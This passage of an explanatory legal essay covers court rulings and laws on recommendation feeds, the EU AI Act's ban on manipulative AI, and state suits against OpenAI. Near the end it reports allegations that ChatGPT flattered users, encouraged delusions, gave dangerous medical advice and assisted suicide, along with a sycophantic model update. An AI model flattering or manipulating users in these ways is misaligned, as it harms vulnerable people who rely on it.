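Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. In August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from her mother's claims about its recommendations. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, the platform can't also treat it as somebody else's. They thought TikTok's feed fell outside the category that the Supreme Court had left open, because it also used information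 such as a user's age. They added that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. The court sent the case back without deciding whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

In the summer of 2025, state judges in New Hampshire and North Carolina avoided the question of expression when they refused to dismiss their states' suits against TikTok, which accuse the company of designing its app to keep children using it compulsively. They treated the suits as being about the company's own conduct in designing a product, regardless of who made the videos. The rulings allowed the suits to continue but did not establish that the accusations were true.

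### Laws on "addictive feeds"

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, is the clearest test of Barrett's question so far. It restricts "addictive feeds", defined as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's consent to show that user such a feed. Posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see are exempt. From January 2027, platforms must also assess whether users are minors.

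The trade association NetChoice challenged the law on behalf of its members. But Nelson (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, said judges would have to examine each company's feed separately. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued on their own behalf. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's rules on personalised feeds. In Davila (2026), *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, he calls such a feed "merely a mirror" that shows users their own interests. The companies say they are telling each user, "we think you will find this interesting". But a predictive model chooses the content, and Davila thinks only that choice would be an editorial judgement. When a platform shows someone cat videos, it isn't because its executives think cats are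 good. The companies pointed out that people had chosen engagement as the model's target, and Davila replied that this choice doesn't express anything either. He contrasted it with rules against hate speech or nudity, which people write because they think the material is bad.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. When staff at X gave extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, they were judging what makes a post worthwhile. A feed also changes users' choices as well as reflecting them. In the experiment on X, switching on the ranking led people to follow accounts they had not followed before. Still, something can influence people without expressing an opinion, as a slot machine does, so California can consistently hold that a feed is powerful and that it expresses no opinion.

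Techdirt (2026) objects that people once made similar claims about television and video games, and that courts have repeatedly struck down attempts to restrict children's access to them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also argues that teenagers have their own right to receive what other users say, so California's addictive-feeds law could violate the First Amendment even if the ranking isn't the platform's speech (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). In defense of the law, California told the court about a girl who lost consciousness after a blackout challenge video reached her feed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

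Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the rules while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Davis reports in *California To Court* that California asked the appeals court in October to uphold the rules. The appeal still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

The rulings on TikTok and California differ on whether a platform's recommendations are its own expression, but the companies lost both times. TikTok lost Section 230 protection in *Anderson* because its recommendations were its own expression, and failed to gain First Amendment protection in California because they weren't. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out that platforms were expected to gain First Amendment protection for their own additions when they lost Section 230's.

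Other states have tried different rules. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. NetChoice is challenging an Arkansas law that would ban algorithms or design features that could "cause" suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). Because the Arkansas law focuses on these harms, a platform couldn't defend itself just by showing that it never intended them. But someone would still have to show that a feature caused the harm, which is difficult when an eating disorder can have many causes.

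Negligence claims can also fail. In November, a California appeals court declined to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### The European Union's rule on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

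The article applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require an intention. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. The European Commission explains in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may count as manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The rule is therefore closer to Pepp and colleagues' account than to Baron's.

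The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary advertising. According to the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. If Ines watches pottery videos and then sees an advertisement for a potter's wheel, the advertiser has used her data but hasn't seriously impaired her judgement or done her significant harm. A system that detects when people are desperate for money and pressures them into ruinous loans would be much more likely to fall under the ban. The feed full of quarrels is a harder case, because it may distort her decisions about when to go to bed, but a few hours of lost sleep probably aren't significant harm.

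The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and remain in force as of December 2026. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the rule requires significant harm, it does not cover everyday persuasion, but it also does little about small effects on many people, which worry Benn and Lazar most.

### The state suits against OpenAI

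On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

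Nobody else posted the chatbot's answers, so OpenAI will find it harder than TikTok did to argue that the content came from other people. It could still argue that the answers are protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, but she did not settle the question for chatbots in general.

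The claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety can be judged without solving the puzzle about intention. If a shop tells customers that a ladder is safe and the ladder collapses, they can complain about what the shop told them, whatever the ladder's designer intended. The states would have to show what OpenAI told people and that it was misleading.

Any claim that the chatbot itself harmed someone also has to address cause and foresight. Some of the people who became deluded or suicidal while using ChatGPT might have done so anyway, and it is hard to prove what would have happened to any one of them without it. The states can point to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it could not have foreseen later harm from a chatbot that flatters people. OpenAI can answer that it withdrew the update within days, as a careful company would.
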